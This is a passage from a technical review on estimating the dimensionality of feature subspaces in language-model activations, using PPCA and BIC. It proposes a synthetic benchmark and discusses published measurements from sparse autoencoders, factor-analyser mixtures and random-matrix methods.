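The squared relative error of a variance estimated from n draws is about (kurtosis − 1)/n, which is 2/n for Gaussian data and 299/n for the rare feature. Ten thousand activations therefore estimate the rare feature's variance only about as precisely as 67 Gaussian ones would. Only about a hundred of the ten thousand contain the feature, and its strength varies among those.

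Superposition hides much of this effect in the background, because a typical direction mixes thousands of features and their sum is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. With 10,000 such features in 1,000 dimensions, the kurtosis is about 3.1 along a random direction and about 5.5 along one feature's own direction. It approaches 300 only where one rare feature supplies nearly all the variance. Tails are therefore heaviest for a strong, rare feature, which is also the kind that produces a clear eigenvalue.

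If the covariance has the PPCA form and the fourth moments are finite, BIC still finds the correct dimension for non-Gaussian data given enough samples, although a false direction can increase the log-likelihood more than it would in Gaussian data.

At practical sample sizes, a single extreme activation can matter more than the average kurtosis. Suppose one activation in a group of 10,000 has a hundred times the typical norm. Its squared norm is 10,000 times the typical value, so it adds as much variance as the rest of the group combined, all in one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests a filter that removes training activations whose centred norm is more than ten times the median. An activation just inside this limit would still add 1% of the group's total variance along one direction. With p = 4,096 and a flat floor, this is about 41 times the variance of a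 typical direction, well above BIC's threshold of roughly 7. So even after filtering, it is worth checking whether k changes when the few largest activations are removed.

Grouping activations by label removes much of the kurtosis. The weekday feature is active in every member of a group of weekday tokens, so its q is close to 1 within the group. Subtracting the group mean removes features whose strength is constant across the group.

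But a narrow group can have a less even floor than a broad one. In a 1,000-dimensional layer, the floor ranges from 0.47 to 1.73 times its average when 10,000 background features vary, and from 0.09 to 2.91 times when only 2,000 do. If only 500 vary, half the directions have no background variance. Narrow groups also have fewer activations, which brings back the problems of high dimension and small samples. Whitening can't supply the missing variance, so local grouping works best when the context still varies widely within each group.

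### Tokens from the same text

BIC treats every activation as independent evidence, but a language model carries information from one token to the next. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this dependence in five models, from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B. They standardised the activations and averaged the dot product between positions a given distance apart in the same text. This autocorrelation decayed more slowly with distance in deeper layers. At long distances it levelled off instead of falling to zero, because each text has its own average activation.

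Other measurements are consistent with this. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) projected activations onto the span of earlier activations in the same text and found that 500 tokens of context explained up to 80% of the variance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signal along a feature's direction persists after the token that activates it and decays more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

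The effect on PPCA depends on how slowly the variation along each direction changes. If the variation is Gaussian with correlation ρ_τ between tokens τ positions apart, then n tokens determine its variance about as well as

n / (1 + 2(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …))

independent activations would. The correlations are squared because a variance is an average of squares.

For example, suppose the data are 100,000 tokens from 200 texts of 500 tokens each. If 30% of the variance along a direction is constant within each text and the rest is independent from token to token, the effective sample size is about 2,200. It is 200 for a direction that is entirely constant within each text, such as one for the topic.

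A researcher who uses an effective n in BIC must apply it to both the penalty and the log-likelihood, scaling the gain in log-likelihood by the ratio of effective to nominal n. Changing only the penalty makes the problem worse. In the example, ln n would fall from 11.5 to 7.7, so the penalty for each direction would shrink by a third and BIC would select more directions.

No single effective n suits every direction, though. When Cagnetta and Acevedo removed one persistent SAE latent from the stretches of text where it was active, the autocorrelation fell by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and dataset. Removing an active latent that didn't persist changed it by less than 1%. The integrated autocorrelation, which adds up the values at all distances, averages over slow and fast directions, so an effective n based on it will be too large for the slow ones and too small for the fast ones.

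Subtracting each text's mean, which Cagnetta and Acevedo do as a check, removes the long-range plateau but also any concept that stays constant through a text. Taking one activation per text avoids both problems but gives a much smaller sample. It is probably the safest choice when texts are plentiful.

Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rises steadily with the token's position in the text. PPCA estimates linear dimension, which is a different quantity, but the finding suggests that early and late tokens come from different distributions. Spacing the samples out makes them less dependent but doesn't remove this difference, so a comparison between two groups should match their token positions.

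### Corrected penalties and other models

When no candidate model contains the true distribution, the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the model's closest distribution to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood lost by using the model in place of the truth. Because the Gaussian log-likelihood uses only means and covariances, the closest PPCA model depends only on the true mean and covariance. Non-Gaussian shape therefore changes how much the estimate varies around the closest model, but not which model is closest. An uneven floor, meaning unequal variance across the directions outside the subspace, does change which model is closest.

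Lv and Liu (2010), in *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models*, derived corrections for this extra variability. Let A be the curvature of the log-likelihood at the closest model and B the covariance of its gradient under the true distribution (not the background covariance of the whitening section). In a correct model the two matrices are equal, so H = A⁻¹B is the identity. With d parameters, and on the scale where larger is better, the corrected criteria are

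- generalised AIC: ℓ − tr H
- generalised BIC: ℓ − ½ d ln n + ½ ln |H|
- generalised BIC with a prior on models: ℓ − ½ d ln n − ½ tr H + ½ ln |H|.

The last version gives a higher prior probability to models whose fitted parameters vary less from sample to sample.

The variance of the rare feature shows how much these corrections can differ. For a single variance parameter, H is (kurtosis − 1)/2, or 149.5 at q = 0.01. With 10,000 activations, the ordinary BIC penalty for this parameter is 4.6. Generalised BIC lowers it to 2.1, and the version with a prior raises it to about 77. The generalised AIC penalty is 149.5 instead of 1. The two generalised versions of BIC change the penalty in opposite directions, so correcting BIC for misspecification doesn't by itself determine whether k should be larger or smaller.

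Lv and Liu worked with regression models and independent observations. They expect the idea to carry over to other settings, but PPCA's singular points would need separate treatment. Basu, Feng and Lv (*Model Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Models*, 2014) extended the approach to many variables and recommended a penalty that also includes a logarithmic factor of the dimension. For a layer of fixed width, none of these corrections grows in proportion to n, so they can delay the rise of k caused by an uneven floor but can't stop it.

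Clustering has the same problem. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed shape of the clusters is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of clusters tends to zero as the amount of data grows. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) had already noted that Gaussian mixtures keep adding components when the true distribution isn't a finite mixture of Gaussians. The dimension in PPCA can't exceed p − 1, but the number of clusters has no such limit when a researcher uses BIC to choose both the number of clusters and their dimensions.

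Letting the noise variance differ between coordinates does not solve this problem. Superposed features point in arbitrary directions and create correlations between coordinates, which no diagonal noise matrix can represent. Drton and colleagues define a family of models between PPCA and factor analysis, in which blocks of coordinates share a noise variance. These models help when the unevenness follows the coordinate axes, as it would if some neurons were noisier than others.

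Replacing the Gaussian with a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t, would reduce the influence of extreme activations. But the model would still assume equal background variance in all directions outside the k-dimensional subspace, so it would still fit uneven background variance as signal.

Sparse latent models can have more latents than dimensions, and they can use the shape of the cloud as well as its covariance. In principle, such a model could tell whether a plane contains three features at 120 degrees to each other or a circle. But it can't be fitted in closed form from eigenvalues, so it needs a separate numerical fit for each number of latents, and BIC's usual parameter count may not give the right penalty. A good fit also doesn't prove that the latents are the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move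 from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

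## Experiments in which the true dimension is known

According to the theory, BIC finds a strong feature subspace over a limited range of sample sizes, and with larger samples it also counts background directions. Researchers can't confirm this with trained language models because nobody knows the true dimension r of any of their features. If BIC selects seven directions for a group of activations, that number may be right, too high because the background variance is uneven, or too low because the sample is small. To tell these cases apart, researchers need data for which they chose r themselves.

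No published study appears to have run BIC, AIC or Minka's formula on synthetic activations with superposed features. The most similar experiments use other methods to choose the dimension.

One approach is to generate activations by summing random directions, each scaled by a random feature strength. Such tests can reveal failures even when the model fits the data well. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark with 16,384 planted directions in 768 dimensions. When every feature fired at the same rate, two kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only three planted directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a learned direction.

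Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to testing whether a method recovers the true dimension. Their autoencoder represents each feature by a group of decoder directions, and a penalty on the group's singular values shrinks unneeded directions. They tested this on synthetic activations with known subspaces by measuring the effective rank of each learned group. The penalty lowered the effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for groups that matched a one-dimensional feature, while groups that matched an eight-dimensional feature still had an effective rank of 7.9 with the penalty. The penalty therefore helps separate small features from large ones, but the effective rank still overestimates the dimension of one-dimensional features by a factor of about four.

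### Transformers trained on five hidden processes

Another approach is to train a small network on data with a known hidden structure. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, five independent processes run in parallel, and each emits one symbol per step. Three of the processes have three possible symbols and two have four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination has its own token, and nothing in the token numbers indicates that five processes produced it.

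To predict the next token well, a network must track what the earlier tokens imply about each process's hidden state. Each process has a three-dimensional latent space, but normalisation removes one dimension, just as three probabilities that sum to 1 have only two free values. Tracking the five processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but because the processes are independent, the network can track them separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions without losing information.

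The main experiment used a four-layer transformer of width 120 and counted the principal components needed for 95% of the variance in the last layer's activations. The count started near 100, fell below the prediction for separate tracking early in training, and settled at 11. Joint tracking would have needed 135 components at the same cutoff. This run alone couldn't have ruled out a preference for joint tracking, because a width of 120 can't hold that many, but networks of width 480 gave similar results.

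The researchers also measured each process separately by varying its symbols while holding the other four processes fixed. They subtracted the mean for each fixed setting, pooled the results, and ran PCA. The numbers of components needed to explain 95% of the variance for each process add up to 14, while the combined data require 12, so the subspaces are nearly orthogonal but overlap slightly.

Theory predicts two dimensions per process, or ten in all. The first two components hold most of the variance for every process, but the two processes with four symbols need four components to reach 95%, probably because the activations also encode the latest symbol. The learned token embeddings have about 12 sizeable singular values, which matches two dimensions for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol alphabet. An estimate slightly above ten may therefore be correct.

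So the structure of the data doesn't fully determine r in the network. In further runs, noise replaced some tokens at random, which made joint tracking necessary for the best predictions. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions first and expanded them later. With heavy noise, an estimate of ten could be right early in training but wrong by the end.

The 95% cutoff worked well because about ten directions held nearly all the variance. BIC should select more than 11 directions unless the remaining 5% of the variance is spread very evenly. One training batch contained 25,000 sequences of eight tokens, or 200,000 activations. If these are treated as independent and p = 120, BIC would add any direction whose variance is more than about 13% above the average variance of the directions after it.

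Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extend the predictions to processes that influence each other. Suppose two agents have three hidden states each and the second agent has two possible actions. Joint tracking then takes 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 dimensions, and separate tracking takes 3 + 3 × 2 − 2 = 7. They hypothesize that the network needs at most the smaller number, so this prediction gives an upper limit for r, not an exact value.

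They also tested whether the network uses the subspaces by replacing the part of an activation that represented one agent with the corresponding part from another sequence. In their main example, this closed about 98% of the gap to the ideal prediction for the altered state, but it didn't work well for every process they tried.

Pretrained language models may separate variables less cleanly. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes subspaces for different variables that aren't orthogonal and contain overlapping information. The dimensions of such subspaces can add up to more than the dimension of the space they span together.

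### Splitting a layer by neighbour distance

PPCA estimates the dimension of one group of activations. Huang and Hahn instead divide a whole layer into orthogonal subspaces without using labels. Their toy network compresses two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, with five dimensions for each group.

In neighbor distance minimization, Huang and Hahn rotate the activation space, split the rotated coordinates into blocks, and train the rotation to minimise the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block. The method relies on at most one feature per group being active at a time. When the activations are projected onto the correct subspace, they lie along a few lines, so each has a close neighbour. A subspace that mixes two groups contains many more combinations of active features, so the nearest neighbours are further apart.

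Neighbour distance is also a rough measure of entropy. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropies of the separate blocks makes the blocks less dependent on each other.

The distance determines the orientation of the blocks but not their sizes. To choose the sizes, the method starts with small blocks and estimates the mutual information between each pair, which is how much one block reveals about the other. If the mutual information divided by the pair's total number of dimensions exceeds a threshold, the method merges the two blocks and continues training.

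In the toy network, training separated the two groups almost perfectly and produced two blocks of six dimensions. Huang and Hahn count this as the correct configuration, although each group occupies only five dimensions. The method couldn't have returned five, because it built its blocks from two-dimensional pieces and had to assign all 12 dimensions to a block. PPCA can treat unused dimensions as noise, so it could return five for one group. But the toy activations contain no added noise, which would make the likelihood at k = 5 close to infinite. A fair comparison would have to add some noise.

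Huang and Hahn tested the method on three more networks. It found the right number and size of blocks in the network with groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features in 12 dimensions. The results were close but imperfect for two groups of 80 features and for four groups of 40 to 160, mostly because the rotation stopped improving before it had fully separated the groups.

The toy networks also didn't always give each group its own subspace. When Huang and Hahn compressed the groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 into ten dimensions, the network superposed the two larger groups, so the activations no longer had four separate subspaces to find, even though the groups in the data were still separate.

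For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five tests based on known circuits. In one test, the model is given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to "17", which it should complete with a number above 32. They ran the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year and used its activations to replace the original ones, one subspace at a time. Replacing the activations in one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid years by about 30 percentage points, while no other subspace had an effect above 6 points.

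They used the Gini coefficient to measure how strongly such effects concentrated in a few subspaces. It is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 when one subspace has nearly all the effect. The average score over the tests and three ways of scaling the effect was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for subspaces from clusters of SAE latents, 0.38 and 0.32 for two partitions based on PCA, and 0.21 for a random rotation.

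The PCA partitions used the block sizes that Huang and Hahn's method had chosen, so the comparison tests the directions more than the sizes. The sizes depend heavily on the settings. Blocks in GPT-2 start with 32 dimensions, so the 32-dimensional subspace for a token's position may be far larger than necessary. Raising the merging threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number of subspaces per layer from 9 to between 12 and 15, but changed the score only from 0.66 to 0.71.

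The method also divided the activations of larger models into useful subspaces. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradicted a fact the model had learned in training. Changing one 256-dimensional subspace stopped the model from giving the learned answer, and changing a 64-dimensional one mainly affected its use of the prompt. This is good evidence that the subspaces have different roles, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions each role needs.

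### A direct test of BIC

A direct test would plant one two-dimensional feature in a background of superposed features and record the k that each criterion selects. Dalili and Mahdavi's model of activations, a sparse sum of points in low-dimensional subspaces plus noise, provides a suitable generator:

x = a + α₁φ₁ + … + α_Mφ_M + ξ.

Here a is a random point on a circle in a random plane, and the φᵢ are M random unit directions. Each background feature fires with probability q and has a Gaussian coefficient when it fires. The noise ξ has the same variance in every direction, equal to 1% of the background's average variance per direction. The strength θ is the circle's variance along each of its two directions, divided by the background's average variance per direction.

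A reasonable baseline has p = 1,000, M = 10,000, q = 0.01, θ = 4 and n = 10,000. The average background variance should stay fixed when M or q changes, because otherwise θ changes too. Each setting needs perhaps a hundred repetitions with new random directions, which takes little compute because each repetition requires only one eigendecomposition.

The predictions follow from the spiked-covariance formula, applied once for the spread of the true background eigenvalues and once for the effect of sampling. With y = p/M and c = p/n, each planted direction should have a sample eigenvalue of about

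ρ = θ(θ − y + 1)(θ − y + c) / (θ − y)²

times the floor, provided that it stands out from the background. The largest background eigenvalue should be the smallest value of

(1 + z)(1 + yz)(1 + cz) / z

over all positive z. BIC adds a direction if its eigenvalue satisfies the earlier condition, ρ − 1 − ln ρ > c ln n. All the values in the next table are predictions, not results.

| Change from the baseline | Predicted k under BIC |
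|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| No planted feature | 0 |
| n = 2,000 | 0 |
| n = 100,000 | about 260 |
| n = 100,000, whitened by the true background covariance | 2 |
| θ = 2 | 2 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0 |
| Planted feature active in one activation in eight | 0 |
| q = 0.1 or q = 0.001 | 2 |
| M = 100,000 | 2 |
| M = 2,000 | 20 to 40 |
| M = 500 | 502 |

With 2,000 activations, the planted eigenvalues should be about 5.7 times the floor and the largest background eigenvalue about 3.3 times the floor. A person would see two directions in the scree plot, but BIC excludes them because its penalty is too high.

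BIC should get the dimension of a feature with θ = 0.5 wrong at any sample size, because it would add the feature's directions only at about 46,000 activations, when it is also about to start adding background directions. The prediction is the same for a feature with θ = 4 that is active in one activation in eight, because its average variance is the same.

The number of background features, M, determines how many activations BIC can be given before it selects more than two directions. For M = 2,000, the limit should be about 7,700 activations, which is why the table predicts a much higher k at 10,000. For M = 100,000, it should be about 580,000. With M = 500, the background doesn't fill the space, so all 500 of its directions have more variance than the small isotropic noise. The covariance then has exactly the PPCA form, and BIC should correctly select 502 directions, but this wouldn't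 help find the circle.

Changing the firing rate q is the clearest test of whether only the covariance matters. An average activation contains 1,000 active background features at q = 0.1 and ten at q = 0.001, but the covariance is the same. If k differed between these settings, the non-Gaussian shape of the data would have a larger effect than the theory allows. At q = 0.0001, each background feature fires only about once in 10,000 activations, so a few unusually strong firings could add extra directions, and the covariance is not enough to predict k reliably.

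The other criteria should select two directions over different ranges of n:

| Criterion | Predicted range of n with k = 2 |
|---|---|
| AIC | about 1,000 to 1,300 |
| sBIC | about 1,000 to 15,000 |
| BIC | about 3,000 to 47,000 |

AIC should do badly here, because its penalty is so low that it starts to include directions from the uneven background almost as soon as there are more activations than dimensions. At the baseline of 10,000 activations, it should select several hundred directions.

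The test should also record whether the selected plane is the planted one, because a criterion could select two background directions and still get the count right. At the baseline, the average squared cosine between the selected and planted planes should be about 0.96.

These settings are probably easier than real activations, because all background features have the same variance and fire independently. A second round of experiments could give the features power-law frequencies and let some of them fire together. The most common background features would then produce large eigenvalues, and BIC should count any that are larger than the circle's before it counts the circle's two directions. Without whitening, there may be no sample size at which BIC selects exactly two directions.

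## Measurements in trained language models

Researchers who study trained language models must choose the number of directions without a known answer to check it against. None of the studies below used BIC or a PPCA likelihood to make that choice. Some researchers fixed the number in advance to save computation. Others kept enough directions to explain a set share of the variance, tried several values on a benchmark, or counted the eigenvalues above the edge predicted by random matrix theory.

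### Ten directions for every region

Shafran and colleagues come closest to the PPCA approach, because they fit a probability model to the activations. Their mixture of factor analysers treats each activation as a draw from one of K Gaussian regions. Region j has a centre μⱼ, a p × 10 matrix Wⱼ and the covariance

Cⱼ = WⱼWⱼᵀ + D,

where D is the diagonal noise matrix of factor analysis, shared by all regions. They place the initial centres by K-means on 4 million activations, then adjust the centres, directions, noise and region weights together by gradient descent on the likelihood.

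They trained twelve of these models, using 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. Each was trained on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection. They fixed the rank at ten to keep training tractable, and the likelihood determined everything else.

Fixing the rank at ten hides any difference in dimension between regions. If a region needs only two directions, the other eight can only fit noise or leftover variation, and if it needs forty, thirty are left out. The regions certainly differ in breadth. As K grows, most of Gemma's regions become narrow, often covering a single token, while most of Llama's still cover broad topics at K = 32,000. The shared noise matrix is a second problem because, in a region with an unusually variable background, some of the ten directions have to fit that background.

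On 10 million Wikipedia activations, K-means centres alone gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared reconstruction error of a mixture with the same number of regions. The ten directions therefore removed roughly a quarter to a third of the variation around the centres. Fitting a model with one fixed rank isn't enough to determine whether the remainder is noise or further structure.

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether individual directions are interpretable. For a sample of regions, a language model read the 12 contexts at each end of a direction and labelled the pattern as semantic or syntactic. Both the model and the human annotators could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. This is weak evidence that all ten directions are real, because the annotators agreed only modestly with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and people can often find a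 theme in a dozen texts. The individual directions are also determined only up to rotation, as in PPCA.

### What BIC would charge for a region

In Llama, where p = 4,096, a region's ten directions have 40,915 parameters (40,960 numbers less 45 for rotations), and its centre adds another 4,096. A mixture of 32,000 regions has about 1.4 billion parameters, and an average region has only 3,125 activations from which to estimate its roughly 45,000 parameters.

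BIC subtracts ½ ln n from the log-likelihood for each parameter. In a mixture, n can be the total number of activations, here 100 million, or the number in each region. The usual formula uses the total, but the region's count fits the Laplace derivation better because only the activations in a region determine its directions. The tenth direction adds 4,087 parameters. For BIC to favor adding it in an average region of the largest mixture, it would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 16,400 using the region's count, or 37,600 using the total.

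The next table expresses this as the true variance that a tenth direction needs, in multiples of the noise floor, after rescaling each coordinate so that all have equal noise.

| Regions | Average activations per region | Variance needed (n = region's own count) | Variance needed (n = 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 8,000 | 12,500 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| 32,000 | 3,125 | 13 | 27 |

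Splitting the space into more regions makes each direction harder to justify, because each direction adds the same number of parameters while each region contains fewer activations. In the largest mixture, BIC would probably cut many regions to fewer than ten directions. It would also give larger regions more directions than smaller ones, partly because they contain more data. Comparing ranks across regions would therefore require subsampling them to the same size first.

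### When the benchmark chooses the rank

Shafran and colleagues varied the rank on two benchmarks, RAVEL and MCQA, which test whether a method can locate a variable inside the model. The researcher moves the selected part of one prompt's activation into another prompt's activation and checks whether the answer changes as it should. In RAVEL, the variables are the country, continent and language of a city. MCQA uses the model's pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

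Shafran and colleagues tried ranks of 10 and 20 with 25 or 50 regions on RAVEL, and ranks of 25 and 50 with 100 or 250 regions on MCQA. They reported the combination that scored best. They then fitted a single factor analyser of the same rank to all the activations. It matched the mixture on RAVEL, but on MCQA it scored 35.0% against the mixture's 80.2% in Gemma, and 34.8% against 70.5% in Llama.

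They conclude that MCQA needs a higher rank than RAVEL and that it needs local regions. The first conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of local regions from the effect of having more directions. On MCQA, the mixture had at least 100 regions, each of the same rank as the single factor analyser, so it had at least 100 times as many directions. A single subspace with several hundred directions might have closed part of the gap.

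Another of their tests shows that RAVEL can't help to choose a rank within regions, because its scores barely depend on the directions. When they used only the region centres and no directions, Gemma's RAVEL scores stayed within about one point of the full model's, while its MCQA score fell from 80% to 39%.

### Groups of directions in a sparse autoencoder

The subspace-aware autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi gives each feature a group of r decoder directions. For each activation, the encoder computes a vector of r coefficients for every group, keeps the s vectors with the largest norms, and sets the other groups' coefficients to zero.

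Measurements on layer 7 of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, motivate the design. K-means was used to divide 120,000 activations into 256 clusters, and PCA with 16 directions was run in each. Reconstructing 30,000 held-out activations from these local subspaces captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for a single PCA with 256 directions.

Each held-out activation could draw on up to 16 of the local subspaces, so its reconstruction could use as many as 256 directions, the same number as the global PCA. The local method does better because it chooses a different set of directions for each activation. This result supports the idea that activations have local structure, but it doesn't show that a cluster has about 16 dimensions, because the choice of rank 16 wasn't tested.

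An average cluster has 469 activations. At that size, BIC would select all of those 16 directions only if the sixteenth had a sample eigenvalue at least about 14 times the average of those after it. The 16 directions would then hold at least 22% of the cluster's variance. Real clusters may well meet this condition, but nobody has reported whether they do.

Dalili and Mahdavi also counted the directions needed to explain 90% of the variance. The count was 14 for prompts containing words for times and 33 for prompts containing place names. It was 10 for a separate sample of temporal content that a sparse autoencoder had reconstructed from natural text. The reconstruction removes variation from the rest of the sentence, which may explain the lower count, but it also loses anything the autoencoder fails to represent.

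Their synthetic tests show why counting latents is a poor way to measure dimension. They superposed features of 1 to 16 dimensions, four at a time, in a 768-dimensional space, and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of latents per activation. With 64 active latents, the autoencoder used about two latents per dimension: 2.0 for a one-dimensional feature, 8.1 for a four-dimensional one and 31.8 for a sixteen-dimensional one. With 32 active latents, the number of latents for a sixteen-dimensional feature rose to 646.8, while a four-dimensional feature still took about eight. The autoencoder no longer had enough active latents to span the large features, so it covered them with hundreds of directions and captured only 47.1% of their variance.

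The subspace-aware version needed 1.2 groups of width 16 for a sixteen-dimensional feature, or 2.1 groups of width 8. But it also used a whole group of width 16 for a one-dimensional feature, so the number of groups gives only an upper limit on dimension. A finer estimate has to come from the singular values within a group.

In the synthetic test of the penalty on those singular values, each group had ten directions available. Without the penalty, groups for one-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.1, nearly as high as the 8.1 of groups for eight-dimensional features. (Effective rank here means the number of singular values needed for 90% of their summed squares.)

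The strength of this penalty, λ, works as a variance cutoff. Suppose one group handles all of a feature, and the feature has variance v along some direction. If the group reproduces a fraction w of the activation along it, the loss from that direction is

v(1 − w)² + λw.

The best w is 1 − λ/(2v), and the direction disappears if v is below λ/2. Unlike BIC's cutoff, this one doesn't fall as the sample grows, but the user has to choose λ.

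The user also chooses the group width. Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 groups in both models, with width 6 in GPT-2 and width 8 in Mistral-7B. They compared widths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in GPT-2 by measuring absorption, which occurs when the latents that normally represent a feature fail to activate and others activate instead. With 30 active latents, reducing the width from 6 to 2 lowered absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% on a test about the first letters of words. On a test about families of concepts such as months and colours, the same change raised it from 7.9% to 19.3%. No single width suited both kinds of feature, as one would expect if features differ in dimension.

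When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the eight-dimensional subspace of the group that best detected month names in Mistral-7B, the probability that the model would repeat a month fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace had no effect. The group therefore holds information that the model uses, but the remaining 40.9% suggests that the model also represents the month elsewhere. Removing fewer than eight directions might have produced the same drop.

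### A rank that falls as the data grow

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in its prompt. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, with 12 examples per prompt and 90 test questions per relation. At layer 30, they recorded the activation at the last token of the question.

They didn't apply PCA to these activations. With the activations as the rows of a matrix H and the corresponding targets as the rows of Y, they computed the cross-covariance

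HᵀY/n

and kept the fewest singular directions whose squared singular values add up to 98% of the total. Unlike PCA, this ignores a direction with large variance if it has no linear relation to the target. In PPCA, directions for the wording or subject of a question would count as signal as long as their variance was high enough.

The rule selected between 68 and 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. As the number of activations grew, however, the rank fell from 69 to 61, then stayed at 61 or 62 for samples of 150 to 210. Tang and colleagues attribute the higher ranks to noise in small samples, which adds weak directions to the tail and so raises the number needed to reach 98%. The rank stayed between 68 and 74, with no trend, when the number of examples in the prompt was varied from 2 to 12.

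BIC makes the opposite error, keeping too few directions when n is small and adding more as n grows. A percentage rule has no penalty and counts the noise instead. Its estimate stabilizes once the noise has averaged out, but at a level that depends on the chosen percentage. Tang and colleagues note that their number depends on both the estimator and the 98% threshold, and they deny that their results imply a single exact "true" rank.

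The number also depends on what the targets encode. If Y encoded only which of the 34 relations a prompt used, the cross-covariance couldn't have a rank above 34. A rank near 70 means the targets also varied within relations, for example with the particular answer. About half of the selected directions may therefore encode something other than the relation.

To test the subspace, Tang and colleagues scrambled the examples in a prompt, which lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%, and then restored part of the activation from the intact prompt. Restoring 73 dimensions raised accuracy to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring the other 4,023 recovered none of it. This is strong evidence that the 73 dimensions contain most of what matters for accuracy at this layer, but it sets only an upper limit on the number needed.

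In Qwen2.5-7B, the same 98% rule selected 45 dimensions, which recovered 83.7% of the gap. When Llama had to infer whether to translate into French or Spanish, the rule selected 92 dimensions, which recovered only 40.5%, while restoring the whole activation recovered 72.0%. A subspace that holds 98% of the linear relation to the target can still miss much of what the model uses.

### Low-rank attention outputs

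*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the dimension of a whole layer's activations at the three places where researchers usually record them: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward network (MLP) and the residual stream, which accumulates both. With 10 million activations of each kind, the effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for the other two. The pattern held across layers, datasets and several families of models.

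They calculate the entropy-based effective rank from the shares of the singular values rather than the variances. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so they are more even and give a higher effective rank. For the ten eigenvalues 5, 2, 1.3 and seven of 0.95, this gives 9.6 instead of 7.95.

Other measures of the attention outputs give different figures from the 60%, which is about 2,460 dimensions in a layer of width 4,096. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 74.7% of the singular values (about 3,060) exceed 1% of the largest. Yet 39.1% of the dimensions (about 1,600) are enough to recover 99% of the prediction quality lost by deleting the attention output. The 39.1% figure is the most informative about what later layers use, while the other two describe only the spread of variance.

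BIC would probably choose a dimension close to the full width. With 10 million activations treated as independent, it keeps any direction whose variance is at least about 12% above the average of the directions after it, and the spectrum of the attention outputs declines far more steeply than this requires.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the decline to the weights. The attention output is O = ZW, where Z holds the combined outputs of the heads and W is a fixed matrix that maps them into the residual stream. For a unit direction e, the variance of O along e is the variance of Z along We, multiplied by the squared length of We. When they plotted the two factors separately, the largest singular values depended mostly on the variance of Z, but W caused most of the fall among the smallest. An uneven noise floor can therefore have causes other than superposed features. In attention outputs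 it comes partly from W, which shrinks some directions for every input, and a background covariance from the same layer would include that effect too.

They used the result to improve sparse autoencoders by initialising the autoencoder's directions inside the leading principal subspace. Together with a different optimiser, this cut the share of dead latents (those that never activate) from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of a million latents. To choose the size of the subspace, they compared the number of dead latents and the reconstruction error at several sizes. This is a sensible way to choose an initialisation, but it doesn't estimate how many directions carry signal.

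### Random-matrix edges and the noise they assume

A few researchers model the noise statistically and treat eigenvalues above the Marchenko-Pastur edge as signal. This threshold is valid if the noise is independent across activations and has equal variance in every direction.

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) uses the edge to shrink networks. The procedure trains a model to a target accuracy, collects activations from one layer and estimates the edge. It then projects the layer onto the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed the edge, and retrains the smaller model to imitate the previous version before moving to the next layer. On average over three text-classification tasks, the procedure removed 80.9% of the parameters of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, and raised accuracy by 1.8%.

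The edge depends on the noise variance σ², which is not known in advance. Ettori bases the estimate of σ² on a quantile of the observed eigenvalues and treats the quantile as a setting. Quantiles near the median gave the best balance of accuracy and compression, while higher ones removed too much. Since the edge is proportional to σ², tuning the quantile also tunes the cutoff. The form of the rule therefore comes from the Marchenko-Pastur formula, but the value of the cutoff is chosen by performance on the task.

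Ettori reports no test of whether the discarded directions behave like independent noise of equal variance. The accuracy of the compressed models can't substitute for such a test, because retraining can restore accuracy lost by removing real directions, and sorting text into two or three classes may need few directions anyway.

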